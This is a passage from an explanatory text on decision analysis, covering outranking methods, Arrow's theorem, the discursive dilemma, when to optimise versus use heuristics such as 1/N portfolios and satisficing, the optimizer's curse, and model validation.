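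The scores from Ana, Ben and Cleo can serve as three equally weighted criteria. Suppose one plan outranks another if it has the support of at least 60% of the weight and nobody vetoes it by scoring it more than five points below its rival. X outranks Y because Ana and Ben support it, and Cleo scores it only three points lower, which is too small a difference for a veto. Z also outranks Y. Ben and Cleo support Z against X, but Ana vetoes it by scoring it six points lower. X doesn't outrank Z either, because only Ana supports it. The method therefore eliminates Y and leaves X and Z incomparable, although Z won under pairwise majority.

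This may disappoint a client in a hurry, but the three people have not settled whether Ana's strong objection to Z should prevail over the other two, and the method leaves that question open. ELECTRE can work with "poor" and "good" without turning them into quantities. According to *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions*, it takes account of reasons for and against, and does not require performances on different criteria to be commensurable. Thresholds can also keep trivial differences from counting, so if a one-point gap means nothing to Ana, she no longer opposes Z against Y. ELECTRE therefore suits a client who failed the commensurability check or who has real vetoes.

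Outranking methods also have drawbacks. Outranking relations need not be transitive, so the analyst may need a further procedure to produce a ranking. The 60% and the five points are choices too, and a veto threshold of seven would have made Z the winner. Without a veto, pairwise counting gives weak protection against a disastrous score on one criterion, since the alternative can still win on most of the others. *Conditions and methods* also reports that ELECTRE and a related family, PROMETHEE, have had mainly academic use, with no known official composite indicator based on either. This describes practice in one field and does not show that the methods work badly, but a client who has to defend a result in public may prefer a sum that people recognise.

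### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Pairwise majority looked promising for X, Y and Z, but a small change can make it produce a cycle. If Cleo raises Y from 5 to 7, a majority prefers X to Y (Ana and Ben), Y to Z (Ana and Cleo) and Z to X (Ben and Cleo). The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Take at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, each of whom ranks the alternatives, with ties allowed. No rule for deriving a collective preference from these rankings satisfies all of the following conditions:

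- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of all the alternatives, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group's preferences always follow.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if everyone's ranking of *x* against *y* is the same in two situations, the group's ranking of *x* against *y* is the same in both.

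Arrow's theorem shows that any rule which uses rankings alone will break at least one condition for some combination of rankings. Majority voting breaks social ordering, and the Borda count breaks independence. This does not mean that groups cannot decide, or that every set of preferences leads to a paradox. For example, majority voting gave a clear ranking with the original scores.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways around it and what each requires. One requires knowing in advance that some combinations of preferences will not occur. Suppose the councillors disagree only about the number of clinics, and each likes a plan less the further it is from their own favourite number. With an odd number of councillors, majority voting always yields a ranking. If their favourites are two, three and five clinics, the plan for three wins.

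Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to have people grade the alternatives instead of only ranking them. The group then ranks the alternatives by their median grade, which meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the medians are 8 for X, 5 for Y and 6 for Z, so X wins. But the grades must mean much the same to everyone. If people apply very different standards, a similar impossibility result holds. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not help unless the strengths are comparable between people. This is why Colorni and Tsoukiàs check commensurability as well as measurement.

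Arrow wrote about combining people's rankings, and his conditions are less clearly appropriate when the rankings come from criteria such as cost and safety. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a rule for weighing criteria need not handle every conceivable combination of rankings. A city that fixes its scoring rule before seeing any offers is closer to Arrow's situation, because the rule must handle whatever rankings the offers produce.

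Cycles among criteria do occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that records the accuracy, speed and output length of 23 language models on 57 subjects, and found majority cycles in 51 of the subjects. A cycle needs only three models, and 23 models form 1,771 different trios, so these cycles need not affect first place. Ranking the models by average rank avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects adding another model could reverse the order of two others. The paper also found many combinations of models and criteria in which the rankings had the same orderly structure as the councillors' favourite numbers, and majority comparison was safe. An analyst with a table of scores can run the same test before choosing a rule.

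### The order of combining

A client made up of several people who consider several values has to decide whether to combine the people's opinions or the values first. Ana, Ben and Cleo have to approve or reject a plan to convert an old school into a clinic. They agree that the plan should go ahead only if both its cost and its safety are acceptable.

| | Cost acceptable? | Safety acceptable? | Overall verdict |
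|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | Reject |
| **Cleo** | No | Yes | Reject |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Reject |

Three people will approve a plan only if it meets two criteria. One thinks it meets both, another thinks it meets only the first, and the third thinks it meets only the second. If they vote on each criterion, the plan passes on both and they approve it. If each reaches an overall verdict and they vote on those verdicts, they reject it by two to one, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

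Colorni and Tsoukiàs remark that the order of aggregation can change the result. It makes no difference for a simple sum. If the three people gave scores and used the same weights for cost and safety, adding over people first or over criteria first would give the same total. With votes, the order can matter because each step loses information. The vote on cost records that two people are satisfied, but not that they are a different pair from the two satisfied with safety.

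This case belongs to a family of problems known as the "doctrinal paradox" or "discursive dilemma". These are related to Arrow's theorem, but the theorem does not cover this case, which has only two alternatives and concerns judgements about connected questions instead of rankings. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare the results on preferences with their earlier theorem, which shows that no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions generally produces consistent collective judgements.

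Voting by criterion gives the committee reasons it can publish, and it makes sense if members are pooling evidence about whether the building is safe. Voting on verdicts avoids approving a plan that most members oppose overall. The committee should choose between the two methods before anyone knows how members will vote, because afterwards Ana will have a motive to prefer one and Ben and Cleo the other.

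### Why the client has to choose the rule

At some point a person has to say what counts as a good compromise, even if a program chooses the rule for combining values, opinions or scenarios. The analyst could list the possible rules, score each on properties such as fairness, simplicity and resistance to manipulation, and have the program pick the best. But these properties conflict, so the analyst would need another rule to combine the scores, and would have to decide how to choose that one.

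That person should be the client, since the choice between X, Y and Z depends on whether Ana's enthusiasm may outweigh Cleo's dislike, and the analyst has no special authority on that. But few clients have views on technical matters such as Choquet integrals. Tsoukiàs notes that people who call one dimension more important than another often don't know what this implies in a formal model, and may disagree when they see the consequences.

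The analyst can ask the council to choose between specific plans instead of between formulas. For example, its three districts might score one plan at 9, 9 and 1, and another at 6 each. The uneven plan has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, and a majority of the districts prefer it, but the even plan has the higher worst score. If the council chooses the even plan, the analyst learns that neither a plain average nor a majority count represents its preferences, and can use the next pair of plans to test a rule that protects the worst-off district.

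## When to optimise and when to use another procedure

Once the council has chosen a rule for weighing cost against travel time and one councillor's views against another's, it can place every clinic plan on a single scale. An optimisation procedure can then handle any of the four problem statements, as Colorni and Tsoukiàs prove by taking each in turn.

To rank the alternatives, the analyst constructs an order as close as possible to the client's stated preferences, finds the best alternative in it, sets that one aside and repeats the search on the rest. Rating works the same way, but the comparisons also include the client's standards. To assign alternatives to classes, the analyst writes the rules for each class as constraints, and a program can look for the assignment that violates the fewest constraints. To cluster them, the analyst turns judgements of similarity into distances and minimises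 a function that measures how badly the groups fit those distances.

The proof shows that optimisation is always possible, but it may be inefficient. Ranking 1,000 applicants by repeatedly finding the best remaining applicant takes 999 comparisons for first place, 998 for second, and so on, or 499,500 in all. A standard sorting method that splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges them produces the same ranking with fewer than 9,000 comparisons. This illustrates Colorni and Tsoukiàs's caveat that ad hoc procedures "might be more efficient".

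"More efficient" can mean that a procedure reaches the same answer with less work, or that it reaches a slightly worse answer with far less work. Advocates of simple rules often go further and claim that a rule can score worse on the model and still do better when the client acts on it. These three claims need different kinds of evidence.

### The same answer for less work

Five groups want a clinic's only meeting room on the same day, and the manager would like to accept as many as possible.

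| Group | Time requested |
|---|---|
| **Vaccination** | 9:00–13:00 |
| **Physiotherapy** | 9:30–11:00 |
| **Staff briefing** | 10:45–11:30 |
| **Diabetes class** | 11:00–12:30 |
| **Antenatal class** | 12:30–14:00 |

A program could check all 32 combinations of requests. The manager can instead accept the session that finishes earliest, cross out everything that overlaps with it, and repeat. This selects physiotherapy, the diabetes class and the antenatal class, and three is the most sessions any timetable can hold.

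The rule works for any list of requests. In a timetable with the largest possible number of sessions, the manager can replace the first session with the one that finishes earliest among all the requests. That session ends no later than the one it replaces, so the swap causes no clash and loses no session. The same argument applies to the rest of the day. Sixty requests have more than 10¹⁸ combinations, but the manager only has to sort the requests by finishing time and go down the list once.

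Other rules fail, though they sound just as reasonable. If the manager accepts the earliest start first, vaccination takes the room and blocks every other session. If the shortest session goes first, the staff briefing blocks both physiotherapy and the diabetes class, which leaves two sessions. Whether the earliest-finish rule works also depends on the manager's aim. If vaccination would serve 300 people and every other session 20, a manager who wants to serve the most people should accept vaccination alone.

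An ad hoc procedure of this kind therefore needs a proof, and the analyst has to check that the proof covers the client's problem. A general optimisation program is easier to adapt, because the analyst can change the objective function and run it again.

### A slightly worse answer for far less work

No known fast method always finds the smallest number of clinics in the clinic-covering problem. A common substitute is the greedy rule, which opens the clinic that reaches the most unserved districts and repeats until every district is served. Suppose site A reaches districts 2, 3, 5 and 6, site B reaches 1, 2 and 3, and site C reaches 4, 5 and 6. The greedy rule opens A first and then needs both B and C, although B and C alone would have been enough.

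The rule can go wrong only to a limited extent. Let the best plan use *k* clinics to serve *n* districts. Whichever districts are still unserved, those *k* clinics could serve all of them between them, so at least one of the *k* reaches at least 1/*k* of them. The greedy rule picks a site at least as good as that one. After *t* steps, the number of unserved districts is therefore at most

*n*(1 − 1/*k*)ᵗ,

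which falls below one by the time *t* reaches *k* ln *n*. So the greedy rule never needs more than *k* ln *n* clinics, rounded up.

For twenty districts and a minimum of five clinics, the limit is 15 clinics. This guarantee is weak, but the greedy rule usually does much better than its worst case. The guarantee is stronger for a fixed budget. With money for three clinics, the rule reaches at least 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the number of districts that the best three clinics could reach.

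The greedy rule would be a poor choice for the city's twenty districts, because a computer can check a million plans very quickly. It becomes more attractive with thousands of possible sites, where an exact search may not finish. Even then, the analyst should try an exact program first. Many such programs track the best plan found so far and a lower bound on the number of clinics any plan needs. If the analyst stops one early with a plan for 52 clinics and a proof that at least 50 are needed, the client knows that the plan uses at most two more clinics than necessary.

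### Satisficing: deciding when to stop looking

The greedy rule saves computing time. In many decisions, however, finding and inspecting the alternatives takes more time or effort than the computation. For these decisions, Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in 1955, a rule for when to stop searching. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes someone who satisfices as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without optimising.

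Suppose the health office is looking for premises to rent. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the office counts each inspection as a loss of two points. If it takes the first premises that score at least 80, one inspection in five succeeds, so it needs five inspections on average. The premises it accepts score 90 on average, which leaves 80 after subtracting ten points for the inspections. If it inspects twenty premises and takes the best, the average score rises to 95, but subtracting 40 points for the inspections leaves 55.

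In this example, the office cannot do better than an aspiration level of 80. Once it has found premises worth 80, another inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding better ones. If it does, the average improvement is ten points. The expected gain is two points, which equals the cost of the inspection. A person who maximised quality minus search costs would therefore satisfice.

The calculation relied on knowing how quality is distributed and what an inspection costs. Artinger and colleagues, reviewing more than sixty years of research, conclude that satisficing is typically inferior to optimisation under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They find that satisficing can be highly effective under uncertainty, where people lack that knowledge. An office that has never rented premises has no distribution from which to compute a level such as 80. It can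 start with a level that seems reasonable and lower it if nothing qualifies after several visits, but it may start too low and accept poor premises.

People do seem to satisfice. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) built a satisficing model in which complexity makes people misjudge the value of alternatives, and tested it on hundreds of millions of moves by very experienced chess players. They found that the moves fitted the model, and they rejected maximisation. Their study doesn't show that players should choose this way, and chess programs that search much further than people have long beaten the best human players.

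### How an optimum can disappoint

An exact optimum is by definition the alternative with the best value, so no procedure can beat it on the same objective function and data. If a simple rule does better in practice, the model must differ from the world. The client may have forgotten an objective, as the business students did. Even when the objectives are complete, the optimum can turn out worse than expected, because optimisation tends to pick alternatives whose value somebody has overestimated.

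An analyst might compare three equally good clinic sites, each with a true value of zero on some scale. The analyst's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The analyst recommends the site with the highest estimate.

For any three numbers, the gap between the highest and the lowest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. The average gap between two such estimates is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the highest and lowest of the three are 0.5 × 3 × 1.13 ≈ 1.69 apart on average. Since the errors are symmetrical around zero, the highest estimate averages half of that, about 0.85. The site with that estimate is really worth zero, so the client should expect to be disappointed by the same amount.

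James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. They also calculated the disappointment when the true values differ. The figures below come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed an error in the original simulation. The gap is the distance between neighbouring true values, and both the gap and the disappointment are measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

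| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 33% | 0.85 |
| **1** | 73% | 0.54 |
| **2** | 92% | 0.21 |
| **3** | 98% | 0.07 |

The disappointment is largest when the alternatives are hardest to tell apart, and it grows with their number. It reaches about two standard deviations with thirty equally good alternatives, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

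The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the overoptimistic estimate rather than in a bad decision. In the example with three equal sites, the analyst's choice does no harm, but the inflated estimate can do harm later. A council that expects 50,000 visits a year from the best site may build a clinic it would have rejected if it had expected 40,000.

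### Correcting the estimates

The curse can also lead to the wrong choice if some estimates are less reliable than others, because the less reliable ones are more likely to be much too high. In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the analyst states a prior distribution before looking at the estimates, describing how the true values of such alternatives usually vary. The analyst then combines the prior with each estimate and ranks the alternatives by the adjusted estimates.

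With normal distributions, the corrected value is

prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean),

where *w* is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls the unreliable ones hardest.

Past clinics in the city have attracted 10,000 extra visits a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A quick survey suggests 16,000 for site A, with a standard error of 4,000. A careful study suggests 13,000 for site B, with a standard error of 1,000.

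| Site | Estimate | *w* | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16,000 | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 | 11,200 |
| **B** | 13,000 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 12,400 |

Option A has the highest raw estimate, but B has the highest after correction. If the prior and the standard errors are right, using the corrected estimates reduces the average disappointment to zero. The analyst still picks the option with the highest value, so the correction changes the inputs to optimisation and is not a reason to stop optimising.

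The prior may be wrong. A new clinic next to a railway station, for example, may have little in common with the city's earlier ones. More elaborate prediction models have a related problem, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to find a better way of making a decision and reported how much better it was. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate the outcomes of decisions that nobody had made.

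Bastani and colleagues tested this practice on the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built simulated data that closely resembled a real case, except that no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range that researchers had published for such systems.

Many researchers try to avoid the curse by choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with a model trained on another. Bastani and colleagues show that this is not enough if the second model is also biased. Machine-learning models usually make cautious predictions where data are scarce, much as shrinkage pulls estimates towards a prior. The resulting errors can make a policy that sends people to places with few earlier refugees look better than it is.

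If earlier assignments were random, the analyst can use a safer check. This takes the people who were randomly sent to the city the new policy would have chosen for them, and weights their actual outcomes to represent everyone. Such estimates can be very imprecise when there are many cities and few people in each. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two teams that had developed refugee-matching systems, and one has since estimated its system's gains without a predictive model. So the simulation undermines the earlier figures, but it does not show that matching refugees by algorithm is useless.

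### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

A well-known comparison of optimisation with a very simple rule comes from investing. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model, published in 1952, finds the portfolio with the best balance between expected return and variance, which measures how much the return fluctuates. For 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which describe how each pair of assets moves together. The simple rule, 1/*N*, divides the money equally among *N* assets and requires no estimates.

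DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a working paper, give an example of what can go wrong. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility, or standard deviation, of 20%. They move almost perfectly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. But suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. The model's weights are then proportional to

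9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second. To buy that much of the first asset, the investor would have to borrow and sell an amount of the second worth more than five times their own wealth. The investor expects this portfolio to earn 14.4% a year. It actually earns 8%, the same as a portfolio split equally between the two assets, but its volatility is 26% instead of 20%.

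*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's model with plain historical estimates, Bayesian versions that corrected the estimates, portfolios that minimised variance and ignored expected returns, and versions that prohibited selling borrowed assets. The data covered American sectors and industries, national stock markets, and shares grouped by company size and valuation. The study used each model to choose portfolios from past returns, then measured what those portfolios earned afterwards.

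The study compared 14 models with 1/*N* on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility. The certainty-equivalent return is the guaranteed return that the investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Turnover measures how much the investor has to trade. None of the models was consistently better than 1/*N* on any measure. A minimum-variance portfolio in which the investor could not sell borrowed assets had the best Sharpe ratios, but its advantage over 1/*N* was not statistically significant in any dataset.

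DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's model would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal shares with 25 assets, and around 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

These figures depend on how good equal shares are to begin with. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive a condition for large portfolios. With *N* assets and *T* months of data, the model has the higher Sharpe ratio only if

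*N*/*T* < (1 − δ²) / (1 + δ²/*S*²),

where *S* is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and δ is the fraction of it that equal shares achieve. If *S* is 0.144, close to that of the American S&P 500 index, and δ is 85%, the right-hand side is 0.78%. For 25 assets, *T* must then exceed 3,205 months. But if equal shares achieved only half of the best ratio, the same formula would require 433 months, or 36 years. The famous centuries therefore reflect both noisy estimates and a simple rule that was already close to the best.

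Yuan and Zhou also explain why a portfolio split equally among assets might come close to the best possible Sharpe ratio. If one common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out across many assets, the portfolio's ratio approaches the best possible one as the number of assets grows. They do not think the S&P 500 meets these conditions perfectly.

### Replies and retests

Defenders of optimisation attribute its poor results to poor inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that short samples of recent returns give implausible expectations, such as a high return for whatever has just done well. When they used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually did better than equal shares. They repeated the argument in a 2025 article of the same title. Two of the three have senior roles at State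 Street Associates, part of a financial company, so they have a professional interest in the question. Their argument is still compatible with the two-asset example, where a sensible investor would have expected nearly identical returns from two nearly identical assets.

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from mean-variance optimisation. Considering more assets helps these investors because it gives them more forecasts to exploit. Before relying on this result, an investor would need reason to believe they have that ability.

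The number and kind of assets also matter. Large investors usually decide first how much to put into broad classes, such as shares and bonds, and then which shares to buy. *Horses for Courses* (Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye, 2020) finds that mean-variance optimisation is better for dividing money between classes, that 1/*N* is better for selecting shares, and that the best combination uses them in that order. This fits the result of *Naive Diversification Isn't So Naive After All* (Dickson, 2016), which compared 15 techniques on eight datasets of individual shares and found none that consistently outperformed 1/*N*.

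Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They compared 12 strategies from the original study with equal shares on six datasets, using ten years of data at a time and deducting trading costs. In 19 of the 72 comparisons, the strategy had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares, with a 10% threshold for significance. The original study found five such cases. About seven would be expected by chance if no strategy were really better, so some of the advantage is probably genuine. No strategy won on every dataset and measure.

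Markowitz's model did considerably better with more data. In the industry dataset, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.06 with ten-year windows and 0.39 with a growing window that used all the earlier data, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. Much of the difference between the two windows came from trading. The model's weights changed so sharply with ten-year windows that turnover was more than four times as high.

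Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026) report in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* that equal shares tend to lag behind the market when a few large companies account for a growing part of its value, especially during bubbles. The researchers used a forecasting model to shift money between equal shares and the market portfolio. In tests on data from 1995 to 2024, the resulting strategies earned more than either portfolio alone after trading costs.

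*Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026) compares three algorithms on the same portfolio problem, which isolates the effect of better optimisation. One algorithm found better values of the objective function, but this did not consistently produce better portfolios on later data. Improving the algorithm did little for the investor once errors in the inputs mattered more than errors in the search. On both NASDAQ and S&P 500 data, all the optimised strategies ended with more wealth than a portfolio split equally among the assets. On the S&P 500 data, however, the equal split had a higher Sharpe ratio and smaller losses from peak to trough.

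### What simple rules get right

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has used the portfolio result as evidence that heuristics, or simple rules for deciding, can beat complex calculation. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, by Collins, quotes him telling investors with fifty funds that the mean-variance method would need about five hundred years of data to do better than 1/*N*.

A method can be wrong on average, which statisticians call bias, or its results can change too much from one sample to the next, which they call variance. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose the best share for an asset is 60%. A rule that always gives it 50% has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. An optimised share that is right on average, but has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, has an average squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, four times that of the rule.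 With four times as much data, the standard deviation halves and the two errors are equal, and with more data than that, the optimised share is more accurate.

Some heuristics do as well as optimisation even when judged by the model being optimised. One that Gigerenzer and colleagues have studied, called "take the best", compares two options on the most important cue and moves to the next cue only if they tie. If four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in a weighted sum, each cue outweighs all the later ones together, so the heuristic always picks the option with the higher sum. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it can pick the wrong option, because it prefers an option with only the first cue, which scores 4, to one with only the second and third, which scores 5.

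Gigerenzer's opponents in psychology treat heuristics mainly as shortcuts that approximate the best answer and sometimes mislead people. Both descriptions can be true of the same rule in different settings, so it is useful to ask when a particular rule works. Collins traced the five-hundred-year claim to its source and found the story "messier" than Gigerenzer's version. DeMiguel and colleagues expected optimisation to do better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large difference between the best portfolio and equal shares. They wrote that they used 1/*N* as a benchmark and did not advocate it.

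Another weakness of 1/*N* is that the result depends on the list of options. If a pension scheme offers four share funds and one bond fund, equal division puts 80% of the saver's money into shares. If it offers one share fund and four bond funds, the same saver puts only 20% into shares. Somebody has to choose the list well, and the rule doesn't help with that.

### Making the optimum less fragile

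Analysts can also deal with bad estimates inside the optimisation. Robust optimisation replaces each uncertain input with a range and looks for the alternative whose worst result within those ranges is best. In symbols, the analyst solves

min over *x* of the max over *u* of *f*(*x*, *u*),

where *x* is the plan, *u* stands for the uncertain inputs and *f* is the cost.

The investor with the two nearly identical assets estimated their returns at 9% and 8%. If each estimate could be wrong by one percentage point either way, the extreme portfolio does worst when the first asset earns 8% and the second, which the investor has borrowed and sold, earns 9%. The portfolio then earns only 2.6%. Equal shares earn at least 7.5%, and putting everything into the first asset earns at least 8%. Judged by worst return, the extreme portfolio is now the least attractive of the three, and the investor found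 this without giving up optimising.

The clinic analyst used the same idea when the health office decided that every district around the lake must keep its service if any one clinic closed. This requirement raised the minimum number of clinics from two to four, and the office can decide whether the protection is worth the two extra clinics.

Robust optimisation is particularly useful when a constraint must hold, as with the strength of a bridge or the supply of blood to a hospital. Its main difficulty is choosing ranges for the uncertain inputs. The plan remains fragile if the ranges are too narrow, but if they are too wide, the client pays for protection against very unlikely combinations of bad luck. An analyst can limit how many inputs may go wrong together, but choosing that limit also requires judgement.

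Robust optimisation does not always beat a simple rule either. One of the models that did worse than equal shares in the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues was a "robust" portfolio that two of them had helped to develop. Yuan and Zhou report a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) that equal shares (1/*N*) are nearly optimal when the investor is very unsure which model of returns is right, so the two approaches may then produce similar portfolios.

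### Choosing a procedure

An analyst can compare optimisation with the alternatives by asking five questions about the formal problem.

| Question | Reasons to optimise | Reasons to use another procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **How large is the problem?** | There are too many combinations to list, but a program can solve it or prove that its answer is close | A few alternatives are easy to compare directly, or the program cannot finish |
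| **How much time is there?** | The same problem will return, so the work of building a model pays off | Someone needs an answer today, or inspecting more options costs more than it is likely to gain |
| **How good are the estimates?** | The inputs are measured, such as distances and prices, or come from long records | The inputs are forecasts from short records, and small changes in them reverse the answer |
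| **Who has to understand it?** | People accept a result that an expert can check | Staff must apply the rule themselves, or people who lose out are entitled to an explanation they can follow |
| **What would an error cost?** | A slightly worse plan would waste a lot of money | A wrong estimate could do serious harm, which calls for a robust version or a cautious rule |

Analysts should check the quality of the estimates first, because a faster program or a longer search cannot correct poor ones. The map of twenty districts contains no forecasts, so the clinic analyst was right to use an exact program for the formal problem. If the office wanted to choose sites by predicted visits, the analyst should correct the predictions for their reliability before optimising. For the meeting room, the earliest-finish rule is as good as any program, and a receptionist can apply it and explain it to a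 group that doesn't get the room.

If the answers conflict, the analyst can test a simple rule and an optimised one on the same data, which neither has used before. The airline that schedules its crews every month can do this easily, and should keep the more complicated procedure only if it gains more than it costs to run. A health office that will open clinics once in twenty years has no comparable record, so it has to rely more on the five questions. Even after a good test, an analyst who tries fourteen procedures and keeps the winner should expect it to do somewhat worse next time, because its result was the highest of fourteen noisy estimates.

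## From a computed answer to a recommendation

An optimisation procedure returns its answer in the model's terms. For the six districts around a lake, with money for one clinic, the output was *x*₁ = 1 and zero for every other site. That is of little use to a council, which needs to know what to build, what the advice depends on and whether the people the clinic will affect are likely to accept it.

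### Checking the answer

An analyst can go wrong at any stage between the client's first worry and the program's output. *Model validation in operations research* (Landry, Malouin and Oral, 1983) therefore attaches a different check to each stage. The definitions below follow Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen's *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*.

| Validation | What the analyst checks | An example of failure |
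|---|---|---|
| **Conceptual** | Whether the ideas and assumptions behind the model suit the problem | The model of Apulia's irrigation policy had no variable for groundwater, although most farmers had wells |
| **Logical** | Whether the formulas and code express those ideas correctly | An analyst codes cheap, medium and expensive sites as 1, 2 and 3 and minimises the total. Two cheap sites then beat one expensive site that costs only a fifth more than either |
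| **Experimental** | Whether the solution method works well and its answer survives small changes in the inputs | An error of one percentage point in one return moved the two-asset portfolio from equal halves to 635% in one asset |
| **Operational** | Whether the intended user can apply the result | A program ranks the sites correctly, but the council needed a sum for next year's budget |

Conceptual validation is the hardest to settle, because competent people can see the same situation differently. Landry's group accepted this, according to Pala and colleagues, while the simulation specialist Robert Sargent wanted mathematical and statistical tests of the assumptions. The authority in Apulia could have used statistics to find out how much water farmers were pumping, but only after someone had thought to ask about wells.

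Pala and colleagues add a check on the data. *A Validation Framework for Bulk Distribution Logistics Simulation Models* (2024) reports that gathering, preparing and validating data typically takes at least a third of a project. Logistics firms, for example, keep their records for operations and accounting, not for modelling.

Many operational researchers consider the ultimate test of a model to be comparing its predictions with real results. A town planning its first clinic has no such results, so its analyst must rely more on questioning the assumptions and asking users whether they could act on the model's answer.

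Tsioptsias, Tako and Robinson (2016), in *Model Validation and Testing in Simulation*, found about forty names for types of validity in the literature and wide agreement that no validation is universal. An analyst who informs a council that a model "has passed validation" therefore tells it very little, and would do better to list the checks and their results.

### What the answer depends on

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the inputs can change before the answer changes. Tsoukiàs advises doing it before making any recommendation, because a solution that changes after a tiny adjustment may reflect arbitrary details of the method more than the client's preferences.

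The best site for a single clinic was district 1, with 90,000 residents in reach, followed by district 6 with 80,000. No other site reaches more than 60,000. Both leading sites serve districts 1 and 6, so the choice between them depends only on whether district 2 has more people than district 5, and not on the populations of the two largest districts.

The estimates are 20,000 for district 2 and 10,000 for district 5. Either could be wrong by almost 10,000 without changing the answer, provided the other is right. But if both are wrong in the unfavourable direction, errors of just over 5,000 each would make district 6 the better site. Varying one input at a time can therefore make a result look safer than it is. Recounting these two small districts would be cheaper than recounting the whole town.

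Robust optimisation builds protection against bad estimates into the search for a plan. Roy's idea of robustness is broader, because the analyst also varies the version of the problem and the procedure for solving it. The analyst might count residents in one version, count patients in another, and treat a neighbouring district as too far away in a third. The analyst then looks for conclusions that hold across all the reasonable combinations, which need not identify a best alternative.

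The three plans that Ana, Ben and Cleo scored show how this can help. Averaging ranks them X, Z, Y; the worst-score rule ranks them Y, Z, X; and pairwise majority ranks them Z, X, Y. Each rule puts a different plan first, but none puts Z last.

Tsoukiàs calls it an error to try different methods to see whether one solution stays "the best", because the methods give qualitatively different results. The warning applies here too, since averages and majorities measure different things. Z's three positions therefore do not prove that Z is good, and an analyst could change the pattern by adding more rules. But if the three councillors cannot agree on a rule, it helps them to know that Z does not come last under any of the rules they are considering.

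### Using the optimiser to find other good plans

In 1979 Brill proposed using the optimiser to produce several plans instead of a single plan for the analyst to test. Brill was writing about public planning, where a model nearly always leaves out something that matters to somebody, so the plan people would like best may score slightly below the model's optimum. Brill and two colleagues developed the idea in 1982 as *modelling to generate alternatives*.

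The analyst first finds the lowest cost, *f*₀, and chooses an acceptable margin, ε. In the form given by Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, the program then solves

min *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

subject to *f*(*x*) ≤ (1 + ε)*f*₀, for *x* in *A*.

Cost is now a constraint, and the weights *w* direct the search. A simple scheme gives a weight of 1 to every site that an earlier plan used and 0 to the rest. Minimising the sum then produces a plan that reuses as few sites as possible.

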